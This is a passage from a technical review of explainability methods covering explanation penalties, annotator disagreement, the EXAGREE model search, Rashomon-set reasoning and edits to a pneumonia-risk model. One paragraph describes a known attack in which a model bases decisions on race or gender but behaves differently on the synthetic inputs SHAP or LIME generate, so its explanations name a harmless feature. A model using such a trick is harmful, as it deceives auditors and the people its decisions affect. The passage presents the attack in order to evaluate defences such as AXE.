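The bank could also mark credit history, but it would then lose any legitimate information in it, and there may be other substitutes. Ross and colleagues suggested a way to look for them. The developer trains a network, trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs the first one used most, and repeats. If accuracy stays high, the data contain another way to reach the same answer, and an expert can judge whether it is acceptable. On the digits with grey squares, the second network had already stopped using the squares, without anyone marking them. By the last round, some networks were using them again. The procedure can reveal substitutes,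 but it doesn't prevent a network from using them.

*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) counts a change in the influence of features associated with a protected attribute as induced discrimination, and reports that leading methods for fair learning can cause it. The paper proposes removing the protected attribute's influence while preserving that of every other feature. In the example, the bank could first train a model that includes age, so that the model correctly gives credit history no effect, and then enter the same age for everyone when making predictions. Grabowicz and colleagues report that methods with this aim have relatively high accuracy and smaller disparities between groups. The approach needs data on the protected attribute and a first model that separates the attribute's effect from those of correlated features,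 which is difficult when they nearly always occur together.

Whether the substitution matters depends on the reason for the expectation. An applicant who only wanted a familiar explanation has no reason to object, but a compliance officer who wanted age to have no influence still has a model that uses it. An explanation that suggests otherwise makes this harder for her to notice.

### How the older results have held up

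*From Attribution to Action* (2025) divides later methods into those that use human marks, which are laborious to collect, and those that need none. Many of the methods that need no marks only require a network's explanations to be stable or consistent with its predictions, so they don't express any stakeholder's expectation.

Doubts about the first kind are almost as old as the methods. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks with masks showing where an expert would look. The masks improved predictions when the test data differed from the training data. But the networks whose attributions moved closest to the expert's regions did not reliably generalise best.

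Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran a more systematic test. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts to the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that correlated with the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. One of their methods penalised explanations that gave weight to anything outside the clothing, and another penalised explanations that failed to match its outline. A third used the same outlines to add training images that showed only the clothing.

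The explanation penalties increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the explanations less. These gains may be somewhat optimistic, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's penalty weight by its accuracy on test images without the shortcut. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut wouldn't have such images.

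They also tested the networks on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. The explanation penalties reduced reliance on the shortcut only in some cases. The colour cast, an image version of the correlated-input problem, was the hardest to remove because it also covers the clothing and no mask can separate the two.

The more plausible explanations were not reliably more faithful. One combination of methods made the network more accurate, less reliant on the coloured square, and much better at highlighting the clothing, but its explanations became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had changed the explanation more than it had changed the network. The improvements carried over mainly to explanation methods related to the one used in training, and much less to LIME and SHAP. A bank that trains with one method and explains refusals with another might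 therefore see little benefit.

Ross and colleagues' success with grey squares therefore looks like a favourable case. Dembinsky and colleagues also used artificial images, and expectations about a few named columns in a loan table may be easier to enforce than expectations about pixels. But Dembinsky and colleagues' results are a good reason to test how the network responds when the forbidden input changes, rather than rely on the explanation that training was designed to improve.

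### Annotators who disagree

So far each case has had one correct explanation. When annotators disagree, the form of the penalty can determine whose view counts. Suppose two annotators think a word should have no importance, a target of 0, and a third gives it a target of 1. A penalty on squared differences is lowest at the average, 0.33, which none of them chose. A penalty on absolute differences is lowest at the median, 0, which is the majority's target.

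*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining annotators' views in hate-speech detection. Annotators had labelled each post and marked the words that justified the label. Agreement on the marked words was 0.49 among the three annotators of each English post and 0.62 between the two experts who annotated the Portuguese comments, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

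Muscato and colleagues trained language models to direct their attention, the weights they give to words when combining them, towards the marked words. The target was either the words marked by a majority, the words marked by anyone, randomly sampled words, or a soft target that gives each word a graded importance. The soft version also replaced the majority label with the annotators' distribution of labels. For one of their two training methods, the results were:

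| Target | Accuracy, English | Distance from annotators' labels, English (lower is better) | Overlap with marked words, English | Overlap with marked words, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.696 | 0.180 | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Anyone | 0.674 | 0.124 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| Random | 0.659 | 0.131 | 0.557 | 0.373 |
| Soft | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.530 | 0.429 |

On the English data, the soft target matched the spread of the annotators' labels most closely, with slightly lower accuracy, and Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets capture disagreement better. But random words achieved most of the same improvement, so the annotators' reasons may have contributed little to it. Random words also had the highest overlap score in English. On the Portuguese comments, where annotators agreed more, the majority target gave by far the highest overlap. Each result comes from a single random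 seed, so small differences may be due to chance.

A developer can also model each annotator separately. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) models each annotator's label together with that person's explanation, and finds that people who choose the same label often justify it differently. The study covers only a few annotators and includes no significance tests. Separate models preserve views that averaging would hide, but a bank that has to give an applicant one decision would still need a way to choose between those views.

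## EXAGREE: choosing among equally accurate models by a stakeholder's ranking

A bank that already has an accurate model could look for another that predicts about equally well and ranks the features as a stakeholder expects, instead of retraining the first one with a penalty. Li and colleagues designed EXAGREE, short for "explanation agreement", to do this search.

Li and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 4 November 2024. The revised version has a fourth author and a new title, and it separates faithfulness from plausibility, which the first version largely merged. The Australian National University lists the revised paper as a journal article, but it gives the journal as CoRR, a preprint repository, and still uses the first version's date. The results below come from the revised version unless stated otherwise.

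### Stakeholder-machine agreement

Three rankings are involved: the one the stakeholder expects, the model's own (for example, by the size of a logistic regression's coefficients), and the one in the explanation the stakeholder receives. Li and colleagues compare each pair with a Spearman correlation:

- Plausibility compares the explanation with the stakeholder's ranking.
- Faithfulness compares the explanation with the model's own ranking.
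- Stakeholder-machine agreement compares the stakeholder's ranking with the model's own.

Suppose a refused applicant expects the order income, late payments, credit history, utilisation, while the bank's model ranks them late payments, utilisation, income, credit history. The ranks differ by 2, 2, 1 and 1, so the agreement is

1 − 6 × (4 + 4 + 1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = 0.

If the bank's letter gives the model's ranking, the letter scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for plausibility. If it gives the applicant's ranking, the scores are reversed.

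Li and colleagues prove that no explanation can score 1 on both plausibility and faithfulness unless the stakeholder-machine agreement is 1. They don't calculate how close it can come, but because Spearman's measure is an ordinary correlation between ranks, the average of the two scores can't exceed √((1 + agreement)/2). This limit is 0.71 when the agreement is 0 and 0.87 when it is 0.5. A letter that ranked late payments first, then income, utilisation and credit history would have a plausibility of 0.6 and a faithfulness of 0.8, which puts its average just under the 0.71 limit. But its ranking would differ from both the model's and the one the applicant expected. Changing the model avoids this compromise, because it changes the ranking that a faithful explanation has to report.

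An appendix to the paper gives a formula connecting the three scores, but it contains a mistake. The correct version is

agreement = plausibility + faithfulness − 1 + 2 × interaction,

where, for n features,

interaction = [6 / (n(n² − 1))] × Σ (kᵢ − eᵢ)(tᵢ − eᵢ),

and kᵢ, tᵢ and eᵢ are feature i's ranks according to the stakeholder, the model and the explanation. The appendix has plausibility + faithfulness − interaction. If all three rankings are identical, the interaction is 0 and each score should be 1, but the appendix's formula gives an agreement of 2.

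The mistake doesn't affect the search, which maximises a Spearman correlation directly. The appendix's conclusion that an agreement of 1 makes plausibility and faithfulness both equal to 1 is also wrong, because such agreement only makes them equal to each other. If the model and the stakeholder have the same ranking, an explanation that misreports it is equally wrong about both. One selected model in the paper's results scores 0.69 in this situation.

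### Sampling models with masks

The search needs a supply of good models, and there are usually too many to list. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, cite a count of more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four with only ten yes-or-no features. EXAGREE uses that paper's sampling method, which adds a layer, called a mask, to the bank's existing model. The mask alters the inputs before they reach the model.

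For example, a scorecard might add 0.5 for each late payment and 0.3 for each unit of utilisation. A mask that multiplies late payments by 0.8 and utilisation by 1.1 changes these weights to 0.40 and 0.33. The bank gets a slightly different model without retraining, and one number per feature describes it completely.

The sampler keeps a mask only if the resulting model's log loss, an error measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, is at most 5% above the original's. If the original has a log loss of 0.40, the limit is 0.42. (Another formula in the EXAGREE paper adds 0.05 instead of 5%, which would allow 0.45.) Li and colleagues write that their method preserves accuracy, by which they mean that the log loss stays within this tolerance.

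They also assume that each model in the Rashomon set can be represented by some mask. They argue that neural networks can approximate any other model, so a transformation of the inputs can turn one model into another. That is plausible for an arbitrary transformation, but a mask with one number per feature is much more limited. If the mask only multiplies and the original model ignores utilisation, no multiplier can make utilisation affect its predictions. The sampled models are therefore only part of the full set.

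*Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, AISTATS 2026) says that such samplers should accept any starting model and error measure, and should return a small set of models whose attributions differ. On an artificial problem and five real datasets, the paper's sampler found a range of attributions at least comparable to that of exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models. This greatly reduces the computation needed for the search. But unlike an exhaustive method, a sample can't show that no model of a certain kind has a given ranking.

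### Searching for the expected ranking

EXAGREE ranks features by permutation importance, which it measures as the increase in error after shuffling a feature. Fisher and colleagues use a ratio instead, but both measures give the same order within one model. The search improves a mask in small steps, so it has to estimate how a small change in the mask would affect the ranking.

Shuffling every feature again at each step would be slow, and it wouldn't show which way to adjust the mask. Li and colleagues therefore train a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, to predict the importances from the mask. They calculate the actual importances of the final candidates, so the network's errors can make the search less effective but don't distort the reported scores.

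Rankings create another difficulty, because a feature's rank stays the same until it overtakes another feature, then jumps. Training by small steps needs a quantity that changes gradually. EXAGREE uses a differentiable sorting network, which replaces each yes-or-no comparison with a partial one. With the curve and steepness that Li and colleagues chose, a lead of 0.01 counts as 53% of a win and a lead of 0.1 as 75%. If there are only two features and one leads by 0.01, its soft rank is

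0.53 × 1 + 0.47 × 2 = 1.47.

A feature's soft rank falls smoothly towards 1 as its lead over the other features grows. The search adjusts the mask to raise the Spearman correlation between the soft ranks and the stakeholder's ranking.

It does this for 50 masks at once (called "heads" in the paper) and stops updating any mask that exceeds the error tolerance. Several masks are useful because different rankings can have the same score. If the stakeholder's order is A, B, C, D, E, then A, C, B, E, D and B, A, C, E, D both score 0.8. Reporting only the best score could therefore hide a choice that the stakeholder should make. Two more terms, each weighted 0.1, encourage the masks to vary.

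A stakeholder can also specify whether attributions should be positive or negative. EXAGREE then adds a sign loss, the average squared difference between the signs of the model's attributions and the expected signs. As written, this formula has the same problem as ordinary ranks. A sign changes only when the attribution crosses zero, so its slope is zero everywhere else and can't guide the search.

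A more basic problem is that permutation importance doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. It is positive whenever shuffling the feature increases the error. A loan officer who wants late payments to raise the predicted risk could therefore get a model that satisfies the sign loss even though late payments lower it.

The results fit this explanation. On the artificial dataset, the model selected from the logistic regression's masks had the five most important features in the expected order, but only two of the five had the expected sign, the same as before the search. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, the number of matching signs among the top six features fell from two to one. A bank that cares about the direction of each feature's effect would do better to impose a monotonicity constraint.

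### Rankings that no good model can give

Sometimes no amount of searching will help. Suppose the bank has found the lowest and highest importance of each feature among all models within its tolerance:

| Feature | Lowest importance | Highest importance |
|---|---|---|
| Revolving utilisation | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Late payments | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Income | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Credit history | 0.01 | 0.04 |

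The compliance officer expects late payments to outrank credit history. Every model in the set meets her expectation, because the lowest value for late payments is above the highest for credit history. The applicant expects income to outrank utilisation, but the value for income never exceeds 0.06 and the value for utilisation never falls below 0.07, so no model in the set meets his expectation.

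Within these ranges, the best ranking for the applicant is late payments, utilisation, income, credit history. The bank's model had the same order in the earlier example, with an agreement of 0, so even the most sophisticated search could leave the applicant with the model he started with.

Li and colleagues use the same argument to prove that a Rashomon set need not contain a model with the stakeholder's ranking. Even when the ranges overlap, such a model may not exist. The ranges for income and late payments overlap between 0.05 and 0.06, but the two importances might rise and fall together, with late payments always at least 0.02 ahead, so that no model puts income first. To find out whether any model does, the bank has to compare the two importances within each model.

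A sample of models can also make a ranking look impossible when it isn't. The lowest and highest importance values in the sample may lie inside the true range, so two features whose ranges look separate might overlap if the bank examined more models. If a bank tells the applicant that no good model ranks income above utilisation, it should say which models it searched.

The bank could also accept a larger error. Li and colleagues raised the tolerance from 5% to 10% and 20% on the artificial dataset. The selected models generally matched more of the expected top features and their positions, but the results for signs were mixed for the logistic regression. A larger set of models doesn't necessarily have a wider range of attributions.

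### What all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues use the Rashomon set for the opposite purpose. EXAGREE looks for one model that gives the expected ranking, while *Partial Order in Chaos* keeps only the statements that hold in every good model. A feature enters the explanation of a prediction only if all the models give its attribution the same sign. Late payments then outrank income only if

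|φ(late payments)| ≥ |φ(income)| for every model in the set.

The remaining pairs are incomparable.

For additive models with squared error, Laberge and colleagues can check this exactly, without sampling. The difference between two attributions can vary from its value in the best model by up to a margin proportional to the square root of the extra error allowed. Suppose the attribution for late payments exceeds the one for income by 0.30 in the best model, and the margin is 0.20 when the extra error is 0.01. The difference then ranges from 0.10 to 0.50, so the order holds in every good model. If the bank allows four times the extra error, the margin doubles to 0.40 and the difference ranges from −0.10 to 0.70, which makes the two features incomparable.

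A very large tolerance would therefore leave nothing to report. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements that survive at each tolerance and choose a tolerance at an "elbow" in the curve, where a slight increase wouldn't remove many more. In their house-price example, the lack of a garage clearly appeared to lower the price of the cheapest house in the best model. But other models with errors within $200 of the best model's disagreed about whether it raised or lowered the price, so the explanation left the garage out.

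A bank could use this method to find which expectations are worth negotiating about. The applicant's expectation is unreachable within the tolerance if every good model ranks utilisation above income, and the compliance officer's is already met if they all rank late payments above credit history. Stakeholders can influence the choice only for incomparable pairs, which good models rank in different orders, and Laberge and colleagues suggest that practitioners use background knowledge to decide those. Their exact methods cover additive models, kernel ridge regression (a more flexible kind of regression) and random forests, but not neural networks. The methods also concern attributions for individual predictions, so a bank would have to adapt them to overall importance.

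Disagreement among good models also affects what an explanation that matches a stakeholder's ranking can prove. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) tested SHAP and LIME on simulated data with known feature effects. The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but some got the direction of effects or the ranking of features badly wrong, even when the model predicted very well. Among properties of the data, correlated features were the main cause. Explanations were more reliable when equally accurate models agreed on them, especially for rankings.

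EXAGREE has the most room to satisfy a stakeholder when equally accurate models rank features differently, but that is also when their explanations are least reliable as evidence about the world. If a loan officer believes that late payments are the strongest predictor of default, finding one accurate model that ranks them first does little to support her belief, because other equally accurate models may rank them fourth. Wang and colleagues found that about 42.5% of the 181 business studies they reviewed made the mistake of treating explanations of a model as evidence about the data.

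### Gains on six datasets

Li and colleagues tested EXAGREE on six datasets, five real and one artificial, from OpenXAI, a collection of benchmarks for explanation methods. Each dataset came with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network. In the main experiment, the neural network served as the bank's model, and the order of the logistic regression's coefficients served as the stakeholder's expected ranking. The baselines were a random ranking, SHAP values, permutation importance for the unchanged network, and a decision tree fitted to the data.

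| Dataset | Unchanged network, permutation importance | Best baseline | Selected model | Change from best baseline | Reported average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | +0.01 | +0.20 |
| Artificial data | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | +0.01 | +0.33 |
| COMPAS | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 | +0.31 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.25 | +0.04 | +0.23 |
| HELOC | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | +0.03 | +0.42 |
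| Give Me Some Credit | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.80 | +0.05 | +0.43 |

The paper highlights the selected model's gain of up to 0.43 over the average of the four baselines, one of which is the random ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, the random ranking scored −0.24 and lowered the average to 0.37. Compared with the best baseline, the selected model scored between 0.01 lower and 0.05 higher.

The paper also reports a gain of up to 0.51, from an experiment in which the bank's model was the logistic regression itself, but this figure doesn't match the paper's table. The three baselines for the dataset scored −0.24, 0.31 and 0.67, an average of 0.25, and the selected model scored 0.70. Its gain over the average should therefore be 0.45, and it beat the best baseline by only 0.03.

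Comparing EXAGREE with the best baseline is a little unfair to it, because the decision tree is a different model. The fairest way to isolate the effect of changing the mask is to compare with the same measure applied to the unchanged network. On that comparison, the score rose by 0.19 on German credit, 0.18 on Give Me Some Credit and 0.08 on COMPAS, and by at most 0.03 on the other three datasets. The 95% intervals, from five random seeds, extend 0.01 to 0.06 on either side. So the search finds models with noticeably different rankings on some datasets, though the selected model's agreement on German credit is still only 0.25.

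The main comparison leaves out gradient-based explanations, which rank features by the slope of the model's output. An appendix includes them and gives the share of feature pairs in the expected order. On Give Me Some Credit, plain gradients on the unchanged network put 98% of pairs in the expected order, compared with 73% for the selected model with permutation importance. The figures were 63% and 59% on German credit, and 78% and 31% on HELOC. On these three datasets, the bank could have come closer to the expected ranking by keeping its network and changing the explanation method.

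The HELOC figures need some caution. The selected model had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 on that dataset, which would normally mean that about 70% of feature pairs are in the expected order, not the reported 31%. Ties between features might explain the difference, but Li and colleagues don't discuss it.

A logistic regression is a convenient stand-in for a person because anyone can repeat the experiment. But its ranking comes from the same data as the network's, so the two are likely to agree more than a bank's model and an applicant would. It also gives every feature a fixed rank, which a person might not. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tests with human participants are still to come. The experiments therefore show that EXAGREE can move a ranking towards a target, but not that anyone would find the resulting explanation more convincing or useful.

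### Faithful to which model?

When the bank's model was the logistic regression, the stakeholder expected exactly the order of the model's coefficients, so agreement was 1 from the start. The bank could have satisfied the stakeholder by showing the coefficients. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that gradient methods reproduced this ranking perfectly on Adult Income, COMPAS and the artificial data, and that LIME scored 0.99 or 1.00. The revised version leaves these methods out of its main comparison.

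The unchanged regression scored only 0.82 on Adult Income under permutation importance, because a feature with a large coefficient can have little effect on the average error. EXAGREE then selected another model that scored 0.90, in effect changing the model to make up for a mismatch between two definitions of importance.

Li and colleagues count this as a gain in faithfulness as well as plausibility, but their formula compares the selected model's explanation with the original model's ranking. If the bank uses the selected model for decisions, the explanation has to be faithful to that model. Suppose the original scorecard has coefficients of 0.5 for late payments and 0.3 for utilisation, and a mask multiplies them by 0.6 and 1.1, giving 0.30 and 0.33. An explanation that ranks late payments first by coefficient would be faithful to the original scorecard but not to the new one.

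Li and colleagues also report that the selected models reduced gaps between men and women in the quality of explanations, such as how well they match the reference ranking for each group. The gaps shrank by up to 0.28, although the search didn't aim for this. Smaller gaps don't necessarily mean fairer decisions, because a model could explain its decisions equally well to men and women and still refuse far more women.

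### Stating a ranking in words

Few applicants could write down a ranking of every feature, so EXAGREE includes an interface based on Google's Gemini language model. The user describes what should matter, Gemini converts the description into a target ranking or approximate weights, and EXAGREE searches for a model that matches them better. The user can then respond to the result in words.

The paper demonstrates this with the neural network for the artificial dataset. The initial model had a plausibility score of 0.49, which left the user dissatisfied. The search then found a model that scored 0.52, which Li and colleagues describe as a 6% improvement. If the score covers all 20 features, swapping two of them in the model's ranking could account for this change, and a real applicant might not notice it. For example, the two features could be four places apart in the model's original ranking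 and five places apart, in the opposite order, in the user's.

The demonstration also raises the problem of incomplete rankings. In the first version, Li and colleagues describe the user as giving the relative importance of five features, while the dataset has 20. A complete target ranking must also place the other 15, so the search may violate a comparison the user cares about to satisfy one the software added. Scoring only the comparisons the user stated would avoid this.

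Gemini could also misinterpret the request. "Late payments should matter most" might be a ranking, a direction, or a complaint about a particular decision. Before searching, the bank should show the user the comparisons Gemini has inferred and ask whether they are right. This would slow the process, but a language model can reply fluently even when it has misinterpreted which features someone wants to count.

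### One model for each stakeholder

If two people expect different rankings, one explanation can't fully match both. Li and colleagues state this as a lemma, though it needs almost no proof. The limit on plausibility and faithfulness also applies to an explanation's agreement with two people. If their rankings have a correlation of 0, any explanation's average agreement with them is at most 0.71. If their rankings are exact opposites, its agreement scores with them always add up to zero, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

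Li and colleagues were more optimistic about disagreement in the first version of the paper, where they argued that the more two stakeholders disagree, the greater the chance of finding a better model for the one the current model doesn't satisfy. Their proof shows only that this person has more room for improvement. Whether a better model exists depends on the Rashomon set. The applicant in the earlier example had plenty of room for improvement, but no better model existed.

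EXAGREE handles disagreement by finding a separate model for each stakeholder. This works well if the stakeholders want the models for different purposes. Two medical researchers could each study a model that reflects their own hypothesis, and the differences between the models might suggest an experiment. The approach suits a bank less well, because the bank has to give each applicant one decision.

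Suppose the bank refuses applicants with an estimated risk above 0.20. The loan officer's model puts an applicant's risk at 0.24, and the compliance officer's puts it at 0.18. Both models are within the 5% tolerance. If the bank uses the loan officer's model, it refuses the applicant and can't explain the refusal with the compliance officer's model, under which it would have approved the loan.

The problem remains even if both models refuse the applicant, because the reasons in the letter must still come from the model that made the decision. If each stakeholder received an explanation from a different model, they would all see their preferred ranking, but most would learn nothing about the actual decision. These explanations could mislead them even if each one was faithful to its model.

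The bank could instead let each stakeholder's model decide the cases that concern them, but an applicant's result would then depend on which employee's model was used. Averaging the models' risk estimates would produce one decision per applicant, but the averaged model would have its own ranking, which might not match any stakeholder's.

The bank could use EXAGREE more defensibly by treating each person's model as a benchmark. Suppose the best available agreement is 0.8 for the loan officer and 0.6 for the compliance officer, and one shared model scores 0.7 and 0.5. The bank could show them both that the shared model scores 0.1 below each person's best option. It would still have to decide whether equal losses are fair, which depends partly on why each person holds the expectation. The bank could also choose a common target by voting over rankings, but it would then have to check whether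 any good model can reach that target.

### What an agreement score can hide

Even a perfect agreement score may not reveal important differences between equally accurate models. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that measures which compare explanations with an ideal one can have this flaw. They criticise six measures, including Spearman's correlation.

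Their example compares a linear model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 to a second model, with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3, that makes similar predictions. The first feature counts 2.3 times as much as the other in the first model and 1.7 times as much in the second. Yet any explanation that gives both features a positive importance and ranks the first higher gets a perfect score for both models. It would also get a perfect score if the coefficients were 0.31 and 0.30. A stakeholder who expects one feature to count for much more could therefore get a model with perfect agreement in which the two features count almost equally, as happened with felonies and misdemeanours in Chen and Ye's network.

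Rawal and colleagues warn that if every explanation is evaluated against the same ideal, an explainer can score well by ignoring how the models differ. That is a good objection to the first version of EXAGREE, in which Li and colleagues treated higher agreement with a reference ranking as a sign of greater faithfulness. It matters less if the score measures only whether a model meets an expectation. The compliance officer wants late payments to outrank credit history in whichever model the bank uses, so she needs a fixed target. But she shouldn't take a high score as evidence that the explanation is accurate.

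That distinction matters because some models give misleading explanations. Rawal and colleagues recreated an earlier attack in which a model decides by race or gender but behaves differently on the unrealistic inputs that SHAP or LIME generate to test it. The explanation then names a harmless feature rather than race or gender. In ten tests on credit and criminal-justice data, two common measures of faithfulness failed to rate the correct explanation above the false ones in half of the comparisons. Both measures alter the inputs, so the attack can distort their scores too.

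Their alternative, AXE, uses only real cases. It finds the cases most similar to the one being explained on the features listed as most important in the explanation, then checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for that case. If the model's predictions are based on race, cases of the same race will usually have the same prediction. The correct explanation scored highest in all ten tests. In one test on COMPAS, it scored 0.99 and the false one scored 0.74.

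EXAGREE chooses models for how their explanations look, so an independent check of the selected model is especially important, even though the method doesn't set out to find deceptive models and its mask of one number per feature gives it limited scope to produce them. AXE can provide part of that check, but it tests whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. A close substitute for race might therefore score almost as well as race itself, so the bank would still have to test how the model responds when the feature changes.

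## Pneumonia risk: when doctors' expectations contradict the data

EXAGREE searches among models with nearly the same error for one that matches a stakeholder's ranking. Most of the methods described so far also judge an expectation by how much accuracy a model loses on held-out data when it meets that expectation. In medicine, this test can be misleading. A model of death from pneumonia learned that asthma lowers the risk, and held-out data supported this. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

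### How the asthma pattern came to light

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

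The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia was true of the data. Asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without asthma patients. They rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed removing. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have noticed. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could see the weight and change it.

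Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom (10.9%) died, and describes each with 46 features, including age, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. They used a generalised additive model with ten added interactions between pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

On 4,352 test patients, this model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but they show that a readable model didn't have to be less accurate on this problem.

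The curves showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the estimated risk. The 1990s project had missed these two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these too, but they would investigate before changing either curve.

### The right sign depends on the use

Suppose that the risks of death are as follows:

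| | Under existing care | If sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 5% | 20% |
| Other patients | 11% | 12% |

Asthma lowers the risk by 6 percentage points in the first column and raises it by 8 points in the second. Both figures are correct. A hospital needs the first to forecast how many of its pneumonia patients will die, and a doctor needs the second to decide whether to send someone home.

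If the hospital used the forecasting model to send home everyone with an estimated risk below 8%, it would send home the asthma patients, and 20% of them would die instead of 5%. The 5% estimate was accurate only because these patients received intensive care, which they would no longer get.

Even the second column isn't quite enough for an admission decision. A patient with terminal cancer might have a 40% risk of death both at home and in hospital, so admission would not improve their chance of survival. The doctor ideally needs to know how much admission would reduce the risk, which requires estimating the risk both with and without admission.

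The hospital's records can't be used to estimate the 20% figure if nearly every asthma patient in them received intensive care. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, and withholding care to collect better ones would usually be unethical. The doctors' expectation therefore adds information that the data lack.

This limits two pieces of advice from earlier sections. The first was to settle a factual dispute about a sign by training a model under each sign and comparing accuracy. Here, the comparison would favour the dangerous sign because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. The second was that a large bank should drop a constraint based on a belief if it makes predictions worse. That advice depends on the data coming from the conditions under which the bank will use the model.

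### Editing a curve by hand

In an additive model, a clinician can correct the asthma effect directly. Caruana and colleagues suggest either deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They centre every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average risk score unchanged.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for such edits. It plots a feature's curve as a series of steps. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, level it with a neighbouring step, set it to zero, or make it monotone with the smallest possible change. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy for all the loaded patients, for those in the selected range, or for a subgroup such as women. It also keeps a history in which users can record the reason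 for each edit, so that a later developer can tell whether the edit was based on a belief or a norm.

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on the pneumonia data with a physician on their team. They made three edits:

- The estimated risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. They raised it to the level of slightly younger patients.
- The estimated probability of death jumped by 4.89% between ages 86 and 87. They replaced the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.
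- They set the effect of asthma to zero.

The first edit reduced accuracy by 0.0004, or two of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. Both had survived, but the edited model predicted they would die. Overall accuracy could not have changed much, because only 28 patients were in the edited age range. The tool also showed that these 28 were disproportionately women, which a team concerned about fairness would want to know.

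Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the asthma edit. A drop in accuracy would not have been a good argument against the edit, because the patients in the data had all received the existing care. But unchanged accuracy wouldn't show that the edit made admissions safer either. In the example above, setting the effect of asthma to zero would give asthma patients roughly the average risk. That is too high as a forecast of their risk under existing care, and too low to use when deciding whether to send them home. They call the edit conservative and say that further experiments are needed to decide whether asthma should raise the risk.

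Wang and colleagues also edited a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 young patients at a hospital. The physician removed several dips in the predicted risk at high temperatures, worried that a child whose temperature fell in one might miss treatment. For very low blood pressure, the physician raised the predicted risk even though many of the readings were probably errors, because a false alarm seemed safer than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, because false alarms do more harm there. These edits therefore depend on values as well as medical knowledge.

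Another edit involved the bumpy curve for fast breathing. A straight line would have smoothed it, but the physician preferred the monotone tool because it kept a flat stretch. That stretch matched children with mild asthma or bronchiolitis, who breathe fast but rarely need treatment for sepsis.

Data scientists who tried the tool on a loan model disagreed about what to edit. The model predicted a lower chance of repayment for people with almost no debt, and five of the seven participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One thought people shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. The other wanted the curve to be monotone, but also worried that the tool would let anyone "just add whatever relationship they want".

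### How a correlated feature can absorb the effect

Deleting the asthma curve by hand is different from removing asthma and retraining the model. Suppose that a hospital has these 10,000 patients, and that wheezing has no effect of its own on survival:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and wheezing | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Asthma, no wheezing | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Wheezing, no asthma | 800 | 88 | 11% |
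| Neither | 8,200 | 902 | 11% |

A model trained on both asthma and wheezing can learn that asthma lowers the risk and wheezing has no effect. If a clinician then deletes the asthma effect, everyone gets roughly the average risk of 10.4%. But if the hospital removes asthma from the data and retrains, the training data contain 128 deaths among 1,600 wheezing patients (8%) and 912 among the other 8,400 (10.9%). The model learns that wheezing lowers the risk by about 3 points, half of the original asthma effect. An asthma patient who wheezes still gets a misleadingly low estimate, and so does a wheezing patient without asthma, whose actual risk is 11%.

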